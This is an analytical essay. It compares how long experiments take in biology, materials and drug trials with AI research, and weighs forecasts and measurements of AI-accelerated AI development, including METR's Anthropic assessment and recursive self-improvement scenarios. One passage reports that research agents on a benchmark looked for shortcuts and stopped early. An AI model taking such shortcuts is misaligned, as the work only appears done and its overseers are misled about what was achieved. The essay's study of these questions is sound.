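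Experiments with living cells have to wait for the cells to grow. Zournas, Incha and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-led semi-automated medium optimization reveals salt as key for flaviolin production*, tested recipes for the liquid in which bacteria grow. Each round took three days, one for preparation and two for growth. Changing the bacteria's genes takes longer. Berkeley Lab (2026) reports rounds of a few weeks in a project to make bacteria produce a jet fuel ingredient, compared with months for manual work. Experiments with plants take even longer, according to *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* (2026), because inserting the genes and growing the plants is slow.

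Studies of animals and patients must last long enough for harm or benefit to appear. Standard toxicity tests in rats run for 28 or 90 days, and cancer tests for about two years. The US Food and Drug Administration gives these typical lengths for clinical trials: several months for phase 1 (safety and dosage), up to two years for phase 2 (benefits and side effects), and one to four years for phase 3 (testing the treatment in many more people).

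| Experiment | Time for one round | Main wait |
|---|---|---|
| Small AI test | 5 minutes | Training |
| Making and measuring a protein | 9 hours | Making the protein and testing it with heat |
| Making a solid material | 22 hours, plus measurements | Heating |
| AI training run with 3 billion parameters | 40 hours | Training |
| Testing growth media for bacteria | 3 days | Growth |
| Engineering a microbe | A few weeks | Building and growing the strains |
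| Toxicity study in rats | 28 or 90 days | Effects of repeated doses |
| Pretraining a frontier model | About 2 months | Training |
| Phase 1 trial | Several months | Effects in volunteers |
| Phase 2 trial | Several months to 2 years | Course of the disease |
| Phase 3 trial | 1 to 4 years | Course of the disease in a large group |

### Three automated laboratories

Rapp and colleagues ran four copies of SAMPLE's search program, which uses a statistical model to choose designs. Each copy started from the same six natural enzymes and tested three new designs per round for 20 rounds. All four found enzymes that withstood temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the originals did.

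Running continuously, the system could have finished 20 rounds in one to two weeks. It took just under six months, including two and a half months when shipping delays paused the work. Even without that pause, a round that needed nine hours took about five days on average, because the robots broke down and people had to restock supplies. Rapp and colleagues think better planning could cut the total to two months, and estimate that human researchers would need 6 to 12 months for similar work.

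The program's computing time was negligible, so a smarter program couldn't have made the rounds much shorter, but it might have needed fewer of them. One copy found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7 and another took until round 17, mainly because random errors in the first measurements had sent their searches in different directions.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran far more experiments in far fewer rounds. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design recipes for cell-free protein production, which Ginkgo's robots then tested. Each round used between 32 and 146 plates, and each plate held 78 recipes, tested four times each. In six months, the project completed six rounds, using 480 plates to test about 29,500 recipes. The best recipe made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the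 previous record of $698, and increased the titer (the amount of protein per litre) by 27%.

The reactions usually ran for 20 hours, about 3% of an average month-long round. Much of the other work was physical. Staff replaced ingredients that had formed solid particles, bought new ones that GPT-5 had suggested, and prepared and loaded the supplies. The last three rounds together took only two months. At busy times, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, so this laboratory had queues too. The AI's designs caused few delays, since only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors.

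It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, which brought a large improvement, the researchers switched to better DNA and a better bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and the paper describing the record to beat.

A-Lab GPSS made 352 samples in 53 days. The goal was to find a battery material that conducts lithium ions well and has a particular crystal structure. People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and AI agents based on GPT-5 proposed the other 263. The agents had one success in their first 75 samples (1.33%) and four in their last 75 (5.33%). Fei and colleagues present this as a fourfold improvement, but a difference between such small counts could easily be chance.

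Another result from the same project shows why some experiments have to follow others. An early sample containing manganese and scandium conducted poorly, and an agent traced the problem to an incomplete reaction at 450 °C. It tried 500 °C and then 550 °C. A closely related material eventually conducted three times as well, but each new attempt required another furnace run.

### More experiments or shorter rounds

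Reports of very fast laboratories usually describe throughput. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) cites a system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours by running tests in parallel. *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026) describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a way to produce six times as much hydrogen. The robot averaged one experiment every 17 minutes, but each may have taken much longer from start to finish.

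A-Lab GPSS has two furnaces that hold six samples each, so it can heat 12 samples in the time it takes to heat one, as long as samples sharing a furnace need the same treatment. At full capacity, it could have made about 730 samples in 53 days, twice as many as it did. More furnaces would raise that number but wouldn't produce any single result sooner.

The original A-Lab, which handles materials that are stable in air, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). Its robots work day and night, though a jam or spill can stop them until a student logs in to help. But a sample needs the same time in the furnace whether a robot or a person prepares it. If heating there also takes most of a day, nearly all of the hundredfold gain must come from handling more samples and leaving less idle time between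 steps.

Automation shortened the rounds in the jet fuel project from months to weeks. One new device inserts DNA into 384 bacterial strains in under a minute, a job that takes hours by hand. Those saved hours can't explain most of the change, so connecting the steps and removing delays between them probably mattered more. Over six rounds, the bacteria's output rose fivefold. The researchers built only about 400 of 800,000 possible genetic designs, according to *Automation and machine learning drive rapid optimization of isoprenol production*.

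Berkeley Lab describes the whole system as 10 to 100 times faster than conventional methods. Cutting each round from months to weeks makes it perhaps several times shorter, so the higher figures must also depend on testing many designs at once and choosing them better.

Laboratories can also shorten a round by replacing its slowest step, as SAMPLE did by making proteins without living cells. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, a review of how researchers design proteins that attach to chosen targets, recommends cell-free methods for the same reason. The review also calls automation essential once rounds become weekly or daily.

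Where growth takes up most of the round, automation mainly saves labour. Zournas and colleagues needed less than four hours of hands-on work per three-day round. Removing the entire preparation day would make their rounds only 1.5 times faster, because the bacteria would still need two days to grow.

### What sets the minimum time

An AI company can usually shorten a pretraining run by using more chips, but a laboratory can't make bacteria grow faster by buying more incubators. Nor does a bigger budget speed up other cells, chemical reactions or the course of a disease in this way.

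Laboratory waits can sometimes be shortened, however. Smith and colleagues incubated some of their plates for only six hours, with shaking, when the usual incubator wasn't available. But finding a faster method takes research of its own, and it may give different results. Long tests of AI agents are also hard to speed up, since extra chips don't make them finish much sooner.

### Small versions and simulations

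A small language model is the same kind of thing as a large one, so researchers can train models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend, at least up to a point. Biologists can't do the same with animal studies, because a mouse differs from a person in much more than size. They do use computer models to choose experiments, but Zournas and colleagues point out that biologists still predict the effects of changes to living cells poorly and often have to rely on trial and error.

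Even changing the container can change which recipe does best. Ginkgo's robots screened recipes in plates with 384 wells, but the record low cost came from small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. Of the six best recipes, the cheapest had the lowest yield in the wells (0.29 grams per litre) but tied for the highest in tubes (3.04). The recipe with the highest yield in the wells came fifth in tubes. Some of this reordering may be noise, since the measurements in the wells varied widely, but AI researchers see similar reversals when they move to larger models.

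### The cost of extra experiments

Laboratories can often run extra experiments more cheaply than AI companies can. A 20-round SAMPLE run cost about $5,200, or $87 per design. Arcee's 33-day pretraining run for Trinity Large used about 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $6.5 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. That would pay for about 1,250 SAMPLE runs, and Arcee's model is much smaller than the largest ones.

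Experiments on microbes can cost even less because microbes copy themselves. A second team in the jet fuel project altered bacteria so that only those making the most fuel could grow. The team therefore didn't have to sort through the millions of variants itself, and the best made up to 36 times as much fuel as the original strain. No AI company could train millions of mid-sized models to see which worked best.

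Once a model exists, AI researchers can copy it perfectly at almost no cost, test all the copies at once and start new experiments from exactly the same state. A biologist's samples, by contrast, always differ slightly, which is one reason Zournas and colleagues tested each recipe three or four times.

### Handling around the measurement

Compared with AI companies, laboratories lose the most time to physical handling. SAMPLE's 20 nine-hour rounds took about 14 times as long as they would have taken back to back, even leaving out the shipping delay. About 9% of its experiments failed, probably because of errors in moving liquids. The training run in *Beam Model Technical Report* also had crashes and interruptions, but it took only about 1.3 times as long as its useful steps alone.

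SAMPLE was an early demonstration, so the comparison exaggerates the usual gap. Still, an AI agent can start a training run with a command, whereas an automated laboratory needs robots, supplies and people to fix jams. AI companies already have much of what automated laboratories are trying to build, so laboratories may have more to gain from automation, at least until a round of experiments takes little longer than the biological or chemical processes themselves.

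### Progress that shortens its own experiments

The best reason to expect AI research to speed up more than laboratory science is that its results can make its own experiments faster. If researchers find a way to train a model with half the compute, they can run the next experiment of the same size in about half the time. They can use the time saved to look for another improvement, as contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun did.

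Most discoveries in biology don't have this effect. Bacteria that make five times as much fuel don't grow five times as fast, and a successful heart drug doesn't shorten the next heart trial. Biologists do improve their own tools, such as cell-free protein production. A cheaper recipe might let a system like SAMPLE test more designs for the same money, but the proteins would still take hours to make, so throughput would rise while latency stayed about the same.

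AI companies lose this advantage if they use every gain to train larger models, and competition or demand for better models may push them to do so.

### Frontier runs as slow science

The largest AI experiments are closer in speed to those in the slow sciences. Pretraining a frontier model takes about two months, which is between the lengths of the 28-day and 90-day rat tests. In that time, Zournas and colleagues could complete 20 rounds with their bacteria, and Smith and colleagues completed their last three rounds.

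Frontier runs also provide weaker evidence about any single change than laboratory experiments do. Smith and colleagues tested each recipe four times on a plate, and a phase 3 trial compares large groups of patients. A company can seldom afford to repeat a frontier run, and it makes many changes at once, so it can't easily tell which change helped or whether the result was luck. Anyone who thinks slow experiments will keep AI from speeding up biology much has good reason to expect the same limit on AI research that depends on frontier runs.

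Drug companies begin with quick, cheap tests, which help them choose what to put into a trial but don't make the trial any faster. They still need years of trials before they can sell a drug. AI researchers are usually said to settle most questions on smaller models, but if frontier models keep showing problems that small ones don't have, AI companies will be in a similar position.

The similarity has limits, because an AI company has more ways to recover from a failure. It can save a model partway through training, fix a fault and continue, or improve a disappointing model with further training. A drug company whose treatment fails in phase 3 usually can't adjust the molecule and continue the same trial. Regulators also don't require an AI company to repeat every stage of testing for each new model, though stricter safety rules could add more fixed waits.

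### How the choice of comparison changes a forecast

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that people can often check ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world, while biological experiments take time and money. AI experiments run entirely on computers, but like biological experiments, many are slow and expensive.

The table shows what happens in different kinds of work if AI does everything except the waiting 30 times faster. The times for bacteria come from Zournas and colleagues, and the others are only illustrative.

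| Kind of work | Work in each round | Wait in each round | Speed-up | Limit with instant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software fault | 8 hours | 10 minutes of automatic tests | 19 times | 49 times |
| Small AI test | 55 minutes | 5 minutes | 8.8 times | 12 times |
| Mid-sized AI test | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| Testing growth media for bacteria | 1 day | 2 days | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
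| Phase 2 drug trial | 6 months | 18 months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

Assuming the same AI, a forecaster who treats AI research as software engineering would therefore expect a speed-up of about 19 times, while one who compares it with drug trials would expect almost none. Small AI tests are closer to software engineering and mid-sized ones to laboratory work, so a forecast for AI research as a whole depends on how much of each kind of test it needs.

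Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. He expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics only modestly, because experiments make up so much of the work in those two fields. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made that important task vastly faster but did little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole.

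In his main example, people account for two thirds of research spending and machines for the rest. If AI takes over a share a of the human tasks and machines become infinitely productive, progress per dollar can increase by at most

1 / (2/3 × (1 − a))²

times. This gives a limit of 225 times if AI takes over 90% of the human tasks and four times if it takes over 25%. The real limits would be lower in fields that depend on telescopes, laboratory instruments or other equipment that AI can't make infinitely productive.

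The square in the formula makes the predicted speedup too large when the remaining work is waiting. With 90% automation, the tasks left to people originally took up a fifteenth of the budget. In Jones's model, research gets 15 times faster because only those tasks still cost anything, and another 15 times faster because the whole budget can now go to them. The second gain is plausible if the money can hire more people, but spending 15 times as much on a 21-hour heating step won't make it 15 times shorter. If the remaining fifteenth is a fixed wait, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 15 times instead of 225. When AI takes over 25% of the tasks, the limit is two times instead of four.

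A forecast also has to account for changes in the waiting time. Suppose better algorithms cut the length of the mid-sized AI test to a third each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples annually. After one year, the three-week test takes one week, and the speed-up rises from 1.9 to 5.5 times. After two years, the speed-up reaches about 14 times. The drug trial would still be only 1.3 times faster. However, the AI test's speed-up would stay at 1.9 times if the company used the efficiency gains to train a larger test model.

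## How much faster do forecasts and measurements say AI research can go?

Most forecasts for fully automated AI research fall between 2 and 50 times the human pace. In the best measurement so far, from autumn 2026, one company with partly automated research was progressing about twice as fast as before. Most of the forecasts account for a shortage of computing power, but hardly any model how long experiments take. The measured speedup would look much the same whether the maximum were 5, 10 or 30 times the human pace.

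### Five researchers' guesses

Forethought's interviews are the forecast that deals most directly with waiting, and one of the oldest. Forethought published them in 2025 but held them in March 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work unaided. In the scenario, a company has 30 copies per employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much thinking. Its computing power grows only at the usual rate, apart from the extra chips needed to run the copies.

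The five interviewees each first estimated how much sooner a project of their own that had lasted at least a month would have finished. They then made the same estimate for 3, 10 and 30 years' worth of progress in the whole field. Their guesses for the overall pace ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, and they stressed how unsure they were.

By Amdahl's law, if everything except waiting for runs goes 30 times faster, research doubles its pace when waiting takes up 48% of the original time, and becomes 20 times faster only when waiting takes up less than 2%. The interviewees named run time as the main constraint, but they didn't estimate what share of their own time it took.

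They also disagreed about how much better the experiments could be. One thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AI could gain a lot by picking more of those. One expected diminishing returns once the readily available advances were used up, unless computing power grew too. Another expected AI to hasten a discovery as important as the transformer.

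Forethought found the five through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Their guesses are useful mainly because the five had waited for large experiments themselves, but the guesses are weak evidence for any particular number.

### The slow corporation

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the 2025 post cited earlier for its arithmetic on long training runs, describes a hypothetical company with far too little time to think, then reverses the comparison to consider one with far more.

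| Company | Researchers | Time | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800, of ordinary quality | 1 week | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 4,000, of ordinary quality | 1 year | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000, as good as the world's best 100 | 50 years | 200,000 |

SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp each get about 10 million chip-years of computing. Most people intuitively expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp, since its staff would hardly have time to decide what to run. The post argues that if having too little time to think slows research that much, having far more should speed it up a lot. AutomatedCorp represents AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year feels like 50 to them. The post estimates that it would progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times.

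This forecast covers only computing power. The post sets aside any differences in serial computing, and readers can imagine that SlowCorp's chips run 50 times as fast and AutomatedCorp's 50 times as slowly. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of computing power, but it leaves out the effect of waiting for experiments to finish. To researchers who think 50 times as fast, a three-week test lasts almost three years.

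The best guess is harder to achieve once the time spent waiting for tests is included. A human team with a six-week cycle, including a three-week test, completes about 173 cycles in 20 years. AI researchers who did everything except the test instantly would complete about 17 in one year. To make 20 years' progress in that year, they would have to shorten the tests, run useful tests side by side or learn ten times as much from each one. The earlier sections give some reason to think they could do part of this, but in the SlowCorp figure it is an assumption.

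The intuition also has a problem. SlowCorp does badly partly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. An ordinary pretraining run wouldn't fit into its week. A company that had always worked under such conditions would have developed very wide training runs and automatic searches over settings, and might do much better. If so, the thought experiment exaggerates the value of extra thinking.

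### A ceiling near 30 times

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that depend on each other. Let L be research labour and C the computing power available for experiments, both set to 1 today. If the two matter equally,

pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The constant ρ measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. When ρ is negative and computing power stays fixed, even unlimited labour can't speed up research by more than a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, a value often used in this debate, the maximum is 2^5, or 32 times.

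| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Small changes in ρ greatly affect the ceiling but barely affect the pace with ten times the labour. A company in the early stages of automation would therefore find it hard to tell which row applied to it.

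Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on retraining, thinks ρ is probably closer to zero than −0.2, which would put the ceiling above 32. His reason is that between 2012 and 2025, the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold, far more than the number of researchers, yet neither input became so scarce that adding more of the other stopped helping.

He finds this less persuasive if progress depends on the number of experiments near frontier size, say those using at least 1% of the largest run's computing power. Frontier runs grew along with the companies' total computing power, so the number of such experiments rose far less. In that case, history provides no test of what happens when labour grows a thousandfold but the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't.

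*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* fitted both versions to data from four leading companies between 2014 and 2024. In the version that counts total computing power, labour and compute could replace each other, so there was no ceiling on the speed of research. They could not in the version that counts near-frontier experiments, where each needed the other. Which version is right depends on whether small runs can substitute for large ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

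A company could also do all its research on smaller models that use a hundredth as much computing. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, making up the difference would take 4.2 years at that pace, or five months at ten times that pace. Smaller runs can also finish sooner, so the company would spend less time waiting and use fewer chips. However, it would miss ideas that only help large models.

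The formula captures none of this because it doesn't include time. It counts two experiments run in parallel the same as two run in sequence, so the ceiling of 32 isn't an estimate of the serial-time limit, which could be lower or higher.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives some of the highest figures. In March 2027 in the scenario, a leading company has AI labour equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, and algorithmic progress is four times as fast. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of a better AI that thinks about 50 times as fast as people, and algorithmic progress is 50 times as fast.

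Critics have objected that this ignores Amdahl's law, since the parts of the work that AI can't speed up will come to take most of the time. The reply is that the scenario's figures already account for bottlenecks. That is a fair answer for March, when the scenario has an enormous workforce running 30 times as fast but gets only a fourfold speedup. That speedup would correspond to about 22% of the original time being spent on waiting that AI can't shorten.

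This answer is weaker for September, when progress speeds up by the same factor as thought. Under Amdahl's law, that would require eliminating all waiting. The scenario avoids this requirement by making the AI researchers more numerous and much better at choosing experiments, so they need fewer experiments for the same progress. This is possible, but almost all of the 50-fold gain then depends on an assumption about the AIs' judgement, which nobody has measured at anything like that level. The scenario includes a shortage of computing for experiments, but it doesn't work out how many experiments must follow one another or how long each takes.

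### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside study of how much AI has sped up research at a leading company, and its results can be compared with these forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

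The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. By this measure, Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends heavily on how METR did the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, and it said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

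Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including recent internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

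METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That last finding is the most directly relevant to the serial-time limit and the hardest to assess. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative, including details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR did see the evidence, took no payment from Anthropic and had no obvious reason to play down a bottleneck. But nobody outside the two organizations can check whether "no bottleneck" means that runs are short,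 that they overlap well or only that they won't matter much within 12 months.

The index measures how fast scores rise in calendar time, not run time or computing power, so it already includes any time Anthropic's researchers spent waiting. That makes it a better guide to the real pace than counts of code or experiments. But it lags behind the research, because a model released in October rests on work done months earlier. It also covers tasks with clear answers, on benchmarks that are increasingly too easy for Anthropic's models.

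Anthropic's figures were close to METR's, though its public wording was more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. A confidential version gave a best estimate slightly under two. Anthropic suspected this was too high but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

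### How fast the researchers must have become

If overall progress has doubled, the people and AI systems doing the research must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts.

Cotra starts from the premise that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute hasn't grown faster than before, so the whole acceleration must have come from algorithms. If algorithms used to account for between half and two thirds of progress, they must now advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

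Better algorithms in turn come from labour and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that growth in experiment compute hasn't sped up. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates, very roughly, that it would take about 10 times as much labour today.

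She means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside, which is very different from having ten times as many colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the same idea "serial labor acceleration" and judges even a fourfold gain very unlikely with Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times with internal models.

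People often misjudge how much AI speeds them up, so a controlled test would be more reliable than their own estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. These were hours of active human work. Halving them wouldn't necessarily halve the time a project takes, because the script still has to run.

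### The chips behind the speed-up

Cotra's estimate is based on experiment compute growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company would speed up that growth by buying chips or taking them from other uses, because extra chips for testing become more valuable once its researchers can test many more ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

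Tadepalli uses a formula that Greenblatt proposed:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also increases research compute K times, labour contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute contributes 45%. If the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI is split in the same way, AI itself accounts for 44% of the acceleration and the added compute for 36%.

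The result depends on how much Anthropic could increase its research compute. Chips are scarce, and those it moves to research can't serve customers or train the next model. AI's direct share would be 57% if research compute grew only by the square root of K, and would stay at 80% if research compute grew no faster than before. Anthropic has not published the figures that would settle this.

Tadepalli and METR are also answering slightly different questions. Anthropic might not have wanted the extra chips without AI researchers to use them, and in that case AI in one sense caused the whole 80%. The distinction matters for forecasts that hold computing power fixed. If a third or more of the present speed-up came from extra chips, a company that couldn't get more would gain less from the next improvement in AI.

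This is still an argument about throughput. Anthropic may have used its extra research chips to run more experiments at once, or to get results sooner by putting more chips on each run, and the formula counts both as the same increase in compute. If the company mostly did the second, part of what Tadepalli attributes to compute came from lower latency.

### Google's steadier line

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

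AI nevertheless wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, but only 11.9% of code changes went through with very little human involvement. A company can thus have AI write most of its code without progressing much faster, either because people still have to direct the work or because writing code wasn't what limited its pace.

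Kavukcuoglu said in November that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, which seems to conflict with the October statement. AI's contribution may have grown between Argon and the three models that followed it, or he may have meant gains too small or too recent to change the index's trend. An executive's comment in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, although Google chose and calculated the index itself. Neither statement covers how long Google's researchers wait for experiments.

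The two companies' figures can both be right. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, which could mean that Anthropic has sped up a lot and some of its competitors haven't.

### Skill as a limit

Agents also still have shortcomings unrelated to waiting for experiments. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 research tasks, from choosing training data to designing architectures. Each task comes with a working solution and a budget of up to 12 hours on one H100 or the equivalent. The score is the share of the gap between that solution and a perfect result that the agent closes on a hidden test.

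OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. Agents tested the wrong ideas, looked for shortcuts and stopped early, and faster chips would not prevent the early stopping.

The scores look worse than they are because a perfect result is often impossible. On some tasks it means a loss of zero, and no language model can predict text perfectly. Karpathy's agent made a useful gain by cutting its small model's loss from 0.998 to 0.970, but that is only 2.8% of the distance to zero. If the pretraining tasks use such a scale, 6.2% could represent real progress. The models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

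*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on another test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, that AI can't yet do so. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon. So the doubling at Anthropic comes from people and AI working together, which is well short of the full automation that Forethought and SlowCorp assume.

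### Doubling under different ceilings

If Anthropic's overall pace is 1.9 times what it was, and the length of its experiments hasn't changed, waiting for them can't have taken up more than 53% of the original research time. Experiments therefore don't limit research to 1.5 times its old speed, unless the true figure lies near the bottom of METR's range.

It does very little to distinguish between the higher ones. The table uses Amdahl's law to show how much everything except waiting must speed up for the overall pace to double, and how the pace changes if that other work then doubles in speed once or twice more.

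| Ceiling | Speed-up of other work needed to double the pace | Pace after other work doubles in speed again | Pace after a second such doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 times | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Distinguishing a ceiling of 5 from one of 30 today would require knowing whether the other work is going 2.7 or 2.1 times as fast, respectively. METR's interval for the overall pace alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Even after working speed next doubles, a measurement with the same relative error would be consistent with all three ceilings. Working speed would have to double about once more before such a measurement could clearly distinguish a ceiling of 5 from the others.

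A good measure of how much faster the researchers work would help sooner. Suppose Anthropic's staff are right that they work 12 times as fast, and algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling on the speedup in algorithmic progress would then be about 3 or 4 times, and the company would already be close to it. If they really work four times as fast, the ceiling would be between 5 and 9 times. Cotra's square-root rule, which has no ceiling, also fits these figures reasonably well.

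This is why the same report can support such different forecasts. Cotra warns that if each gain in AI speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the trend similarly. Both extend the trend because no bottleneck has been observed, which is reasonable for the next step or two. But if progress were about to level off at five times its old pace, no clear bottleneck would have appeared when it was at twice the old pace.

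The limit on research speed can also change as researchers approach it. Anthropic may have achieved part of its doubling by shortening its experiments or by settling more questions on small models, and doing more of either would raise the limit. Or it may have removed delays in coding and analysis, which it can only do once. The published index would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, we would need the run lengths, queue times and number of large experiments behind each new model, and no leading company has released a full set of those figures.
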